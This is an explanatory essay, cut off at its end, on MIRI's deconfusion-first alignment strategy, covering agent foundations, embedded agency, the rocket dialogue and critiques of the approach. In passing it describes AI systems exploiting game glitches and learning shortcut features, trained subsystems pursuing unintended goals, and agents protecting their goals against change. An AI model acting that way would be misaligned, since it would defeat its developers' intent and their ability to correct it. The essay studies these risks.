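# MIRI's deconfusion-first strategy: its rise, its abandonment, and what that implies for the argument behind it

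## MIRI and its research before 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. In 2017 and 2018 its leaders argued that nobody could reliably make such systems safe while still confused about what optimization, goals and agency are. They put nearly all of MIRI's effort into removing that confusion, work they called deconfusion. In 2020 they judged that their main research programme had largely failed, and since 2023 MIRI has mostly pressed for an international stop to progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders still believe the original argument. Some researchers think they gave up on the research too soon, and others think the argument was wrong from the start. The ideas behind the argument took shape between 2013 and 2016, in mathematical work very unlike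 other AI research.

### Alignment and how neural networks learn

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and any more capable systems that follow.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a huge number of adjustable values, or parameters. Developers start with random values and train the network by gradient descent. They run it on examples and compute a single figure, the loss, for how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Calculus then gives, for every parameter at once, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and the training program moves each parameter slightly the other way. With θ for the parameters, L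 for the loss and η for the size of the step, one step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

and training repeats it a very large number of times.

Developers choose a neural network's layout, training examples and loss, and gradient descent finds numbers that work. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. The numbers are unlabeled, and a single one can take part in many unrelated computations, so reading them tells a developer very little. Researchers have learned to trace some of what happens inside a network, but a low loss by itself shows only that the network did well on the examples, not how it did so.

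In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retold an old parable about this. The US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to measure brightness. The story may not be true, but they added one that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich had told them about his own laboratory, where a classifier learned to identify insects from the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides. More capability doesn't obviously help. If a program rewarded for its score in a video game is good enough to find a glitch that yields points, it will exploit the glitch and stop playing the game as its developers intended.

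### From the Singularity Institute to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By MIRI's own account, they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, now known as the alignment problem. From about 2006 to 2012, its staff mainly built communities, including the "rationality community" that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think well, and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

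By 2013 the institute had taken its present name, handed the Summit to Singularity University and spun off its rationality training as a separate organisation. MIRI (2013) then announced that it would cut back on public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. The announcement divided the open questions about Friendly AI into "philosophy problems", which people are too confused about to state crisply, and "math problems", which they can state. How to extrapolate human values was a philosophy problem. MIRI already held most of its later idea of deconfusion, though not yet under that name: it hoped that every philosophy problem would eventually become a math problem, as the question of what information is had done when Claude Shannon defined it mathematically in 1948.

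MIRI had more mundane reasons for starting with the mathematics. Good philosophical work on the subject was hard to buy, and mathematicians would work on a precisely stated problem whether or not they cared about AI risk. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft result, for example, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had read it and commented. Neither reason bears on whether the main difficulty of alignment lay in the mathematics. But the change did get more research done. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute produced roughly as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in all earlier years combined.

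### The 2014 agenda

On 23 December 2014, MIRI released a technical agenda that guided its research for the next two years, later renamed *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). It listed three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals that are actually beneficial, and making the agent cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes. An "agent" here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Most of the agenda covered the first challenge, because Soares and Fallenstein thought it offered the most questions that researchers could start on immediately. Critics came to call this part "highly reliable agent design", after its heading in the agenda, while MIRI came to call the research "agent foundations".

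Soares and Fallenstein argued for beginning with theory rather than with existing AI systems. They started from a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead produced a circuit that used the tracks of its circuit board as a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein reasoned that a smarter-than-human system would find stranger tricks, so good behaviour in tests could not justify much confidence in its behaviour outside them. Developers would also need to know precisely what problem the system was solving and why it could be expected to solve it. Soares and Fallenstein thought developers could work on specifying the problem before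 real systems were available, but would need those systems to understand why they could be expected to solve it.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by tracing the tree of all possible moves and replies and working backwards from the ends. The tree is far too large to build, but the method defines what a practical shortcut should approximate.

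In some parts of the document they claimed only that theory would make aligned systems easier to develop, but elsewhere they held that where mistakes can cost lives, "it is crucial that certain theoretical insights come first". They also answered an objection critics would later press, that decision theory and logic sound like general AI research and have no special connection with safety. They replied that people might well build a smarter-than-human system without such theory, using poorly understood shortcuts, but would then probably be unable to align it. If that is right, ordinary AI progress will not supply the missing concepts, because it can do without them. The chess analogy makes the claim somewhat plausible but can't establish it, since Shannon's tree was a condition for justified confidence in chess programs, and no one's life depended on those programs.

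### Embedded agency

Most of the agenda concerns the question of how a reasoner should act when it is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world, and able to change itself. MIRI researchers first spoke of "naturalized" agents and later settled on the term "embedded agency".

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the problem of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no controller, her head is too small a part of the world to hold an accurate model of it, and she is governed by the same physics as everything else.

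A good theory of Alexei exists. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 under the name AIXI:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that might be the environment. The last sum covers every program that outputs a given series of observations o and rewards r when a universal computer U runs it on the agent's actions a. A program of length ℓ(q) gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(q), so simpler hypotheses count for more. The alternating sums and maxima then pick the action with the highest expected total reward up to time m, assuming the agent keeps choosing well. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is uncomputable,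 so it can't be part of any world it considers possible. An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails.

Even choosing an action is difficult for Emmy. To choose, she must compare what would happen under each available action. If she knows her own workings well enough to predict that she won't take an action, she can't make this comparison, because the ordinary formula for the probability of an outcome given an action, P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A), becomes zero divided by zero.

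The five-and-ten problem shows a worse failure. An agent whose only goal is money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", and suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. P is then true, because the agent does get 5, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would guarantee P, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that whenever one can prove "if P is provable then P is true", one can prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, so the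 agent takes the five if it searches long enough, and searching longer doesn't change this.

Decisions that involve other agents raise a related problem. Suppose a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The copy will make the same move, so the program does better by cooperating. But standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and therefore leads the program to defect. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that no one had a satisfactory general rule for such cases, including those where the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language or matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time.

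Emmy also has difficulty because she is smaller than the world she reasons about. Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. If the true world is too big to be on the list, many of the theorems that justify the method no longer apply. A small reasoner also can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone could have the full blueprint and still not know which chute the ball will fall into, because the calculation is too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this "logical uncertainty", because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

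Self-modification raises another problem, because an agent that designs a smarter successor can't check in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. The agent has to trust the successor on general grounds, most naturally that the successor reasons in a similar way and that this way of reasoning is sound. In formal logic, that argument leads to inconsistency, for reasons that go back to Kurt Gödel. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that this might seem to be an artefact of logic that doesn't affect practical systems that use probabilities, but replied that many of the same obstacles had appeared in early probabilistic logics.

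In 2017 Garrabrant regrouped the agenda under four headings. Decision theory kept its name. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) places logical uncertainty and the problem of learning about a world from inside it under "embedded world-models". It places trust in successors, along with most of the work on correction and on learning human values, under "robust delegation". The fourth heading, "subsystem alignment", was new. It concerns the danger that an optimizer searching for a solution will find one that is itself an optimizer with other aims. This is the part of the abstract work closest to gradient descent. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the known ways of optimizing look like "finding a bunch of stuff that we don't understand" and seeing whether it accomplishes the goal.

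MIRI also rated its own progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), based on the most important result of each year. Logical uncertainty together with embedded learning got 5 in both 2015 and 2016, decision theory got 3 in both years, and trust in successors rose from 3 to 4. Tolerance of human error got 1 in both years, and the specification of values rose from 1 to 2. The 5 for 2016 presumably reflects logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that have not yet been proved. MIRI was a small institute, with a budget that its *2017 Updates and Strategy* puts at $1.65 million for 2015 and $1.75 million for 2016, and its ratings of its own work deserve some caution. Even so, they show an awkward pattern, with most of the progress on the topics closest to existing mathematics and very little on those that deal directly with what people want from an AI system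 or how to correct one.

### The machine learning agenda of 2016

By 2016 machine learning was advancing fast enough that some at MIRI expected AGI sooner than before. On 27 July, MIRI announced a second agenda in *New paper* (2016), for advanced systems that resemble present-day machine learning, and planned to spend about half of its research time on it. Taylor and colleagues proposed eight topics. One was mild optimization, or how to build a system that stops once it has achieved a goal well enough. Another was how to define goals in terms of the state of the world, so that a system can't satisfy them by tampering with its own sensors. A third was how to train a system to form cautious concepts. For example, a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty should assume that the cat is not food. MIRI intended the new agenda for a future in which AGI came fairly soon and developed fairly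 directly from current methods, and it kept the 2014 agenda for a wider range of futures.

The agenda produced little. Jessica Taylor, who led the work, gave her reasons for leaving it in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, a personal statement whose title uses the agenda's initials. She had mainly worked on getting a system to notice when its training data leave a question open, and in retrospect this looked to her like a dead end. On many of the other problems, she and her colleagues had reached a slightly better but still vague picture. She thought the problems were very hard. The group had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but without the strong intuition that a solution must exist, which had motivated the agent foundations problems. For several of the agenda's problems, it wasn't even clear how to state them mathematically. MIRI's *2017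 in review* (2018) confirmed that the institute had reduced its focus on the agenda, having found it "less obviously tractable" than its other work, and that the agenda's researchers had moved to other projects.

This was a weak test of whether theory aimed at machine learning could succeed. Taylor admitted that, although she was officially in charge of the agenda, she had mostly worked on other things, including logical induction, and that the official story was therefore somewhat misleading. She came away more convinced that the essential problems of AI safety are philosophically as well as mathematically hard, and that trying to formalize people's current thinking about them would fail because that thinking is confused.

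## The argument for deconfusion first, 2017 to 2018

Like Taylor, MIRI's leaders thought confusion was the main obstacle, and they proposed to work on it directly. Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director and had co-written the 2014 agenda, gave their fullest explanation in his *2018 Update*, from November 2018. He credited other MIRI staff with many of the ideas and much of the wording.

### What MIRI meant by deconfusion

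Deconfusion, in Soares's words, means making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His first example was infinity. At the age of ten he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity should still be infinity, and he wondered what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides:

$$8 + \infty = \infty \;\Rightarrow\; 8 = 0$$

He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as muddled. By twenty he was no longer muddled, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians had worked out.

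Cantor counted two infinite collections as the same size if their members could be paired one to one with none left over. Adding eight new items to the counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) doesn't change the size, because the new items can be paired with 1 to 8 and each old number n with n + 8. The childhood argument goes wrong at the subtraction, because removing infinitely many of the counting numbers can leave none, eight or infinitely many, depending on which ones are removed. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single value. Soares, who didn't claim to be cleverer than Cantor or the mathematicians of 1700, could think clearly about infinity because other people had done the work and passed it on. MIRI hoped to do the same for AI developers.

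He also took examples from physics and calculus. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects by following an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a mathematical language for it, and in Soares's telling reduced those pages to three lines. Archimedes did useful work in differential and integral calculus thousands of years before anyone made calculus simple enough to teach. Soares argued that these fields could begin to build properly and quickly only once someone had formalized the intuitions and many researchers could share them accurately.

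This is convincing as a claim about how sciences grow, but the same examples give little support to the idea that understanding has to come before use. Archimedes got his results without a formal calculus, and Faraday made his discoveries before the theory existed. Faraday also had a laboratory, and Maxwell's equations summarized many experiments on real magnets and wires, whereas nobody in 2018 had a smarter-than-human AI to experiment on.

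Soares thought that the study of AI risk had already gone through one round of deconfusion. He recalled that in 1998, people who later became serious thinkers about it said that the economy was already superintelligent, or that "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old could skip this confusion by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares believed that machine learning researchers began to take the risk seriously only after the main people warning about it had stopped talking nonsense. That may be right, but AI also became far more impressive in those twenty years, which would have made the risk easier to take seriously however well anyone explained it.

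The concept of deconfusion explains why MIRI was proud of work that looked useless to outsiders. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted, wrote that without the concept, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". Soares valued logical induction because it had left him a little less confused, and he didn't expect engineers to use it. He admitted that this kind of progress was hard to demonstrate. For the moment, people had to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, and showing what the new understanding let them do added only weak support.

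### The rocket analogy

In October 2018 Yudkowsky had illustrated the idea with a fictional dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem". It is set in a world that has aeroplanes and cannons but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics, where people have begun to talk about flying to the Moon. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, whose initials are also MIRI. Alfonso, a friendly sceptic, has read that malevolent spirits might take over spaceplanes. He assumes that any real safety problem is one for aircraft engineers, who could test fins that keep a plane stable in high winds. Beth tells him that the problem is more basic, because nobody knows how to point a rocket so that it gets to the Moon. She says that a rocket launched with its nose pointed at the Moon won't arrive, whoever launches it.

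Alfonso suggests aiming at where the Moon will be and steering along the way. Beth can't prove that every version of this plan fails, but when she asks him to sketch his rocket's path, he can only say that it goes from the Earth to the Moon. She also suspects that fins stop working high up, so a pilot who was badly off course couldn't turn around.

Her own research strikes him as beside the point. Her institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth over and over, on a perfectly spherical planet with no air. Beth knows perfectly well that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. She works on the cannonball because anyone who could really plan a Moon landing would find it easy, and nobody in her world can do it. With Newton's mechanics it takes one line. A cannonball circling at speed v just above a planet of radius R accelerates toward the centre at v²/R.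 Gravity supplies the acceleration g, so

$$v = \sqrt{gR} \approx \sqrt{9.8 \times 6{,}370{,}000} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ metres per second}$$

Yudkowsky modelled Beth's problems on MIRI's. Her name for the cannonball question, the "tiling positions" problem, is based on "tiling agents", MIRI's name for the question of how an agent can trust its successors. Her "logical undiscreteness", which the reader recognises as calculus, stands for logical uncertainty.

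Alfonso accuses Beth of wanting mathematical certainty in a world with unpredictable conditions such as rain. She denies it. She says a theorem about a rocket in a vacuum guarantees nothing about a real rocket, but an engineer who has the theorem can add steering jets and perhaps reach the destination. She tells him the chance of success is now roughly zero, and she is trying to raise it from there, not from 99% to 100%. Simplified mathematics also lets researchers catch each other's mistakes. If one of them states exactly what a design does in a given situation, another can show that it does something else, but nobody can refute a plan as vague as Alfonso's.

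Soares made the same point about MIRI's mathematics. He did not expect solutions to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned AGI, but hoped they would give future developers "an unobstructed view of the problem". MIRI had already used the comparison in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which separates choosing a landing site on the Moon from getting a rocket to its destination at all. In AI terms, the first problem is deciding what goals a system should have, and the second is being able to give it any particular goal. MIRI thought the second problem was unsolved even for simple goals.

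The dialogue works well as an explanation of what MIRI was doing, but it is a weak argument because Yudkowsky's readers already know that Newtonian mechanics is the missing theory and that a rocket pointed straight at the Moon will miss, whereas nobody knows the corresponding facts about AI.

The history of spaceflight is also messier than the dialogue suggests. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, accepts that a Moon flight needs Newtonian mechanics but lists other problems that were at least as hard. Rocket fuel had to be powerful enough to lift the rocket and stable enough not to destroy it. Chemists developed such fuel partly through theory and partly through trial and error, and tetranitromethane, one of the oxidizers they tried in the 1920s and 1930s, tended to explode and blow off fingers. A spacecraft's heat-resistant tiles had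 to survive temperatures from about −155°C to 1,650°C, which took new materials and a lot of stress testing.

The post then discusses what someone who wanted to reach the Moon should have done in earlier centuries. In 1800, it would have been a mistake to scold chemists for not working on Moon flight, since later rockets depended on discoveries in chemistry. It would also have been a mistake to stop theoretical work on orbits. In 1400, so much was missing that the best step would have been to invent systematic science. If AI resembles this history, theory is necessary but there is no special reason to do it first, and it may be impossible to tell in advance which work will matter. Beth could accept most of this, since she says herself that it is hard to know beforehand which questions are important. But her institute's priorities also depend on the belief that trajectories will take the most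 total time to solve, and the dialogue gives no reason to believe the same of alignment theory.

### The argument in steps

The following is Soares's argument, though he didn't number its premises. It includes one addition, from a MIRI fundraising post of December 2017, that gives the reason for doing deconfusion first.

1. If people build smarter-than-human AI, it will apply very powerful optimization to real problems. The more powerful the optimization, the more precisely people must aim it.
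2. Today's concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" can't support that precision, even in the hands of researchers who care a great deal about safety.
3. Developers can reach AGI without better concepts, as evolution reached human brains without understanding anything.
4. Ordinary AI progress therefore can't be relied on to supply the concepts, and someone has to look for them separately.
5. Someone has to find them before AGI arrives, because developers can't align most kinds of AGI after the fact without years of delay.

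Human evolution illustrates why a system's aim might matter more as the system grows more powerful. Natural selection favoured genomes that spread their genes, but it produced brains that pursue things that merely went along with spreading genes, such as sweet food and sex. The difference hardly mattered while people had few ways of getting these things without also spreading their genes. Then they became clever enough to invent ice cream and birth control. Soares feared that gradient descent would have a similar result. Developers would train a system to do well by one measure and get a system that pursued something else, and the gap would show once the system was capable enough to exploit it. Evolution is only one case, however, and developers, unlike evolution, can look at what they are making and change course.

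Soares supported the claim that present concepts are inadequate mostly by describing his own confusion. He wrote that if someone pressed him to explain what he meant by "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. In his main example, some alignment problems seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat human champions at chess and Go, reason only about a board, so nobody needs to worry that they will take over the world, even with implausible amounts of computing power. But it is hard to define reasoning about the real world. It can't require the system to literally consider a hypothesis that matches reality, since ancient people reasoned perfectly well without knowing that physical equations describe the universe. It might mean building little representations of the whole of reality, but then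 someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't. Soares couldn't explain this, and he suspected that the questions themselves were confused.

Some of this confusion may be easier to remove than Soares thought. In the discussion under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a reader, John Maxwell, pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses. In mathematics and most of machine learning, it means finding the highest or lowest point of a function, as gradient descent does when it lowers the loss. MIRI also used it for what an agent does when it changes its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and that conflating them was causing MIRI unnecessary trouble. The distinction is useful and takes only a paragraph to draw, but it doesn't resolve Soares's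 main worry. He wanted to know when a search for low loss produces a system that pursues goals, and which goals those will be. Separating the meanings makes that question easier to ask, which somewhat supports deconfusion but not the view that it takes an institute many years.

The danger in this argument comes from its third step, which Soares and Fallenstein had already taken in 2014. Soares told Taylor in 2017 that he would worry noticeably less if he thought developers had to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable system. Recent progress suggested that they didn't. MIRI had observed in its April 2017 strategy update that AlphaGo went from losing to even the weakest professionals to dominating the best within months, without a large conceptual advance. MIRI concluded that AI might need fewer conceptual breakthroughs than expected to rival people in other areas.

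The argument that the concepts must come first also depends on MIRI's view of how a good outcome might come about. MIRI (2017) worked backwards from such an outcome, asking at each stage what would most likely have led to it. Humanity would need a stable period in which to decide what it wants, and before that, some technology that ended the immediate danger from AGI. MIRI thought the most likely source of that technology was an aligned AGI with no more abilities than the job required. Its developers would need enough of a lead over competitors to spend time on safety, and they would need to know what problem each part of their system was solving and how the parts worked together. MIRI compared this understanding to that of the designers of secure software, who can explain simply why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities.

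MIRI believed that most approaches to AGI would not allow such an account. Developers would therefore have to choose a suitable approach early, and they could do so only if someone had already worked out what makes an approach suitable. MIRI's research was meant to work this out. Some readers mistook the list for MIRI's own plan for building AGI. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that MIRI was trying to "de-confuse itself" about which approaches suit alignment so that AGI developers could choose better.

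Early in 2017, Taylor gave similar reasoning when she wrote up the motivations for MIRI's agent foundations research, as MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported. She distinguished top-level reasoning, which an AI system's designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level gives rise to and the designers don't understand. AlphaGo's designers, for example, understood its search through possible moves and its training procedure, but not what the trained network was doing when it proposed a move.

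Taylor then assumed that the first AI systems able to change the course of history would be good at choosing actions by their consequences. On the default path of AI development, nobody would know how to build this ability into the top level, so it would arise in subsystems, with what amounted to a random goal. MIRI preferred to find a simple core of good reasoning and build AI around it. Taylor acknowledged that even someone who accepted this whole chain of reasoning had no clean argument for studying MIRI's particular topics, such as decision theory. The choice of topics rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

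### Necessity, tractability, timing and MIRI's own effort

Four claims support the deconfusion-first strategy, and each could be false while the others are true. The necessity claim is that people who lack clear concepts of optimization, goals and agency can't reliably align smarter-than-human AI. The tractability claim is that a small group of today's researchers could develop those concepts. The timing claim is that they could do so before anyone builds AGI. Finally, MIRI held that its own staff and money would do the most good on this work. Someone who accepts only the necessity claim has a reason to want AI development to stop but no reason to fund the research.

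The five steps above are the case for the **necessity** claim. Soares also applied it to existing AI research, writing that even major progress on making current systems robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice".

The strength of this claim depends on how much clarity alignment requires. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, separated four cases that people had made for MIRI's mathematical research. The most modest is only that the work is of some use. The deconfusion case is that becoming less confused about agency will help with alignment, and that there is no hope of alignment otherwise. The two more ambitious cases are that alignment needs a precise theory. One requires a theory exact enough for developers to build at least one advanced system they understand,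 and the other requires a theory that lets them predict roughly what any AI system will do, including one built by methods they don't understand.

As Rice and Manheim pointed out, the argument for deconfusion doesn't require a precise theory. It may be enough for people to be much less confused than they are now. This makes it easier to believe that deconfusion is necessary, since hardly anyone thinks developers can align a superhuman system if they can't think about it coherently. But it also weakens the link to MIRI's research, because people can become less confused in many ways, including by experimenting on existing systems.

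MIRI based its strategy on the necessity claim without professing to have proved it, and its wording was often more cautious than "no hope". In April 2017 MIRI wrote that a major research effort over several years "may be necessary (and not too far off from sufficient)", and that a deep understanding of how AI systems achieve objectives was "likely to be critical". In the December post, MIRI described only the most probable route to a good outcome and allowed that other routes deserved some of the world's resources. Soares wrote that he and his colleagues "suspect" today's concepts are inadequate.

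In a part of his update headed "Why this research may be tractable here and now", Soares gave four reasons for thinking that MIRI in 2018 was one of the places and times where a certain kind of research becomes much easier.

Soares's main reason was MIRI's record. He credited its researchers with helping people understand that AI accidents are an important risk, and that an aligned AI is possible at least in theory. The second point draws on a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't now want people to die. An agent that judges actions by their consequences has the same reason to protect its goals, so an AI that started with good goals would tend to keep them. Soares also credited MIRI with new decision theories, logical induction, some smaller theorems and early statements of several problems from the 2014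 agenda.

His other reasons were that MIRI's staff, many of whom had trained in physics, shared a taste for getting foundations right; that their current ideas seemed to be connecting; and that AI as a whole was flourishing, which tends to spark theoretical ideas too. He mentioned stumbling on a solution to the original tiling agents problem while working on something else. New research directions also let MIRI use good engineers, whereas before it could speed up its work only by finding a rare kind of mathematician.

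This is a reasonable case for expecting more results of the same kind, but a much weaker one for expecting the particular concepts that the necessity claim calls for. Most of the items on the list are either statements of problems or theorems about idealized reasoners, and none provided a way to aim a powerful optimizer. Soares judged the record a success "according to me, at least", but in March 2017 he had predicted only "limited" public progress that year on tolerating human error, specifying values and trusting successors, the lowest rating on MIRI's scale. He expected this partly because researchers would be spending their time on other, unpublished work, and partly because he thought progress in some areas would be hard.

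Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough confusion, and pass the understanding on to the people who would need it, before AGI was built. He gave no date and said that he and his colleagues were quite uncertain when the deadline would fall. On 30 April 2017, MIRI had announced that its senior staff now expected AGI moderately sooner than before. MIRI's researchers disagreed about timing, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have developed AGI by 2035.

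This claim had the least support of the claims. Soares believed that putting the alignment problem into precise terms was "likely to be a serial challenge", meaning that researchers can't reach some insights until earlier ones have matured. If so, extra staff can shorten each stage but can't work on all the stages at once, and nobody knew how many stages there were. Expecting AGI sooner therefore made the work seem more urgent but also less likely to finish in time. Soares drew the first conclusion, wrote that "haste is essential", and set out to hire.

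In the spring of 2017 MIRI still planned some outreach, mainly exchanging views with leading AI companies, safety researchers and funders, and it had a joint research project with DeepMind. By November 2018 Soares had ruled outreach out as a goal. He wrote that MIRI was not trying to change the field of machine learning, persuade anyone or recruit people to the cause, and was "simply and only" trying to make progress on the core problems of AI alignment.

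He thought outreach had some value, but that most research motivated by concern about AGI already served to win influence or build the field. An extra person would therefore do more good on the core problems, and MIRI was better at those. He also thought persuading a large field could wait, because deconfusions regularly come from small communities thinking the right kinds of thoughts, as with Faraday and Maxwell, and spread quickly once the concepts make sense, as with Bostrom's book. This reasoning was part of why MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private.

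The historical evidence for this is weak. People remember the small groups that succeeded and forget the ones that got nowhere, so a few famous cases are poor evidence of how often small groups succeed. Faraday and Maxwell are also an odd example for a group planning to keep its work to itself, because Maxwell could do his part only by reading what Faraday had written. The argument from MIRI's particular strengths is better but narrower. Soares was deciding where MIRI should spend its next dollar, not telling every safety researcher to do mathematics. He named OpenAI's Paul Christiano as someone else taking on the core problems directly, and he recommended the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, to people looking for work.

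MIRI (2018) put its spending at $2.1 million in 2017 and about $3.5 million in 2018, and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. It hoped to hire ten new research staff over 2018 and 2019.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Even if Soares was right that everyone was confused about optimization, it doesn't follow that anyone had to remove the confusion before building powerful optimizers. People have often built useful machines before they understood them. Steam engines, for example, came before the laws of thermodynamics.

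Thermodynamics eventually told engineers things they could hardly have found by tinkering. One is the greatest share of its heat that any engine can turn into work. If the engine takes in heat at temperature T_h and gives it off at a lower temperature T_c, both measured from absolute zero, that share is

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

An engine running between boiling water at 373 kelvin and a room at 293 kelvin can thus turn at most about 21% of its heat into work, however well someone builds it. Finding this limit was deconfusion in Soares's sense, and it was valuable. But engines were pumping water before anyone could have written down the formula, and physicists developed the theory partly by thinking about engines. An inventor who insisted on understanding heat before building an engine would have lacked the machines that helped people understand it.

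The example doesn't count against everything MIRI believed. A blog post about the *London Futurists Podcast* uses it to argue that AGI, too, could arrive before anyone understands it, since language models already show abilities their designers didn't anticipate. Soares made the same point about evolution. He claimed only that people need clear concepts to aim AGI, not that they need them to build it. A fairer test is therefore whether engineers have controlled machines without a theory of control, and the steam engine is awkward for MIRI here too. Builders used spinning governors to hold their engines at a steady speed before mathematicians had a general theory of how they worked. The governors sometimes made an engine's speed swing up and down, and engineers adjusted them until it stopped.

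The obvious reply is that those engineers could recover from their mistakes. A burst boiler kills the people standing near it, but others can examine the wreckage and build the next one with thicker walls. If a system much more capable than people pursues the wrong goal and they can't stop it, there may be nobody left to build another. Soares regarded AGI as a likely cause of "existential catastrophes", disasters from which humanity never recovers. This is why Yudkowsky has Beth worry about fins that stop working high up. If the first failure may be final, developers need good grounds for confidence before they switch the system on.

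This answer explains why a method that worked for boilers might not work for AGI. But it establishes only that developers need confidence early, and doesn't settle how they should get it. They might get it by making their mistakes on weaker systems, where mistakes do less harm, as long as those systems go wrong in the same ways as stronger ones. Critics of the deconfusion-first strategy have mostly relied on this possibility. Soares doubted it because he thought some of the difficulties begin only once a system reasons about the real world. But he said he was still confused about what such reasoning requires, so he couldn't yet say when the difficulties would begin or whether a weaker system would show them first.

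## Logical induction as an example of deconfusion

Soares kept returning to logical induction as an example of deconfusion from MIRI's own work. It had been the "big announcement" in MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016). MIRI published the problem, the solution and the proofs, so outsiders can judge how much confusion logical induction removed.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Most people, if asked for the $10^{100}$th digit of π, would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten. Yuan (2016) pointed out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that nothing about this is random. The digit has a definite value that nobody has the computing power to work out, so this is logical uncertainty, like the uncertainty about the ball in Soares and Fallenstein's box.

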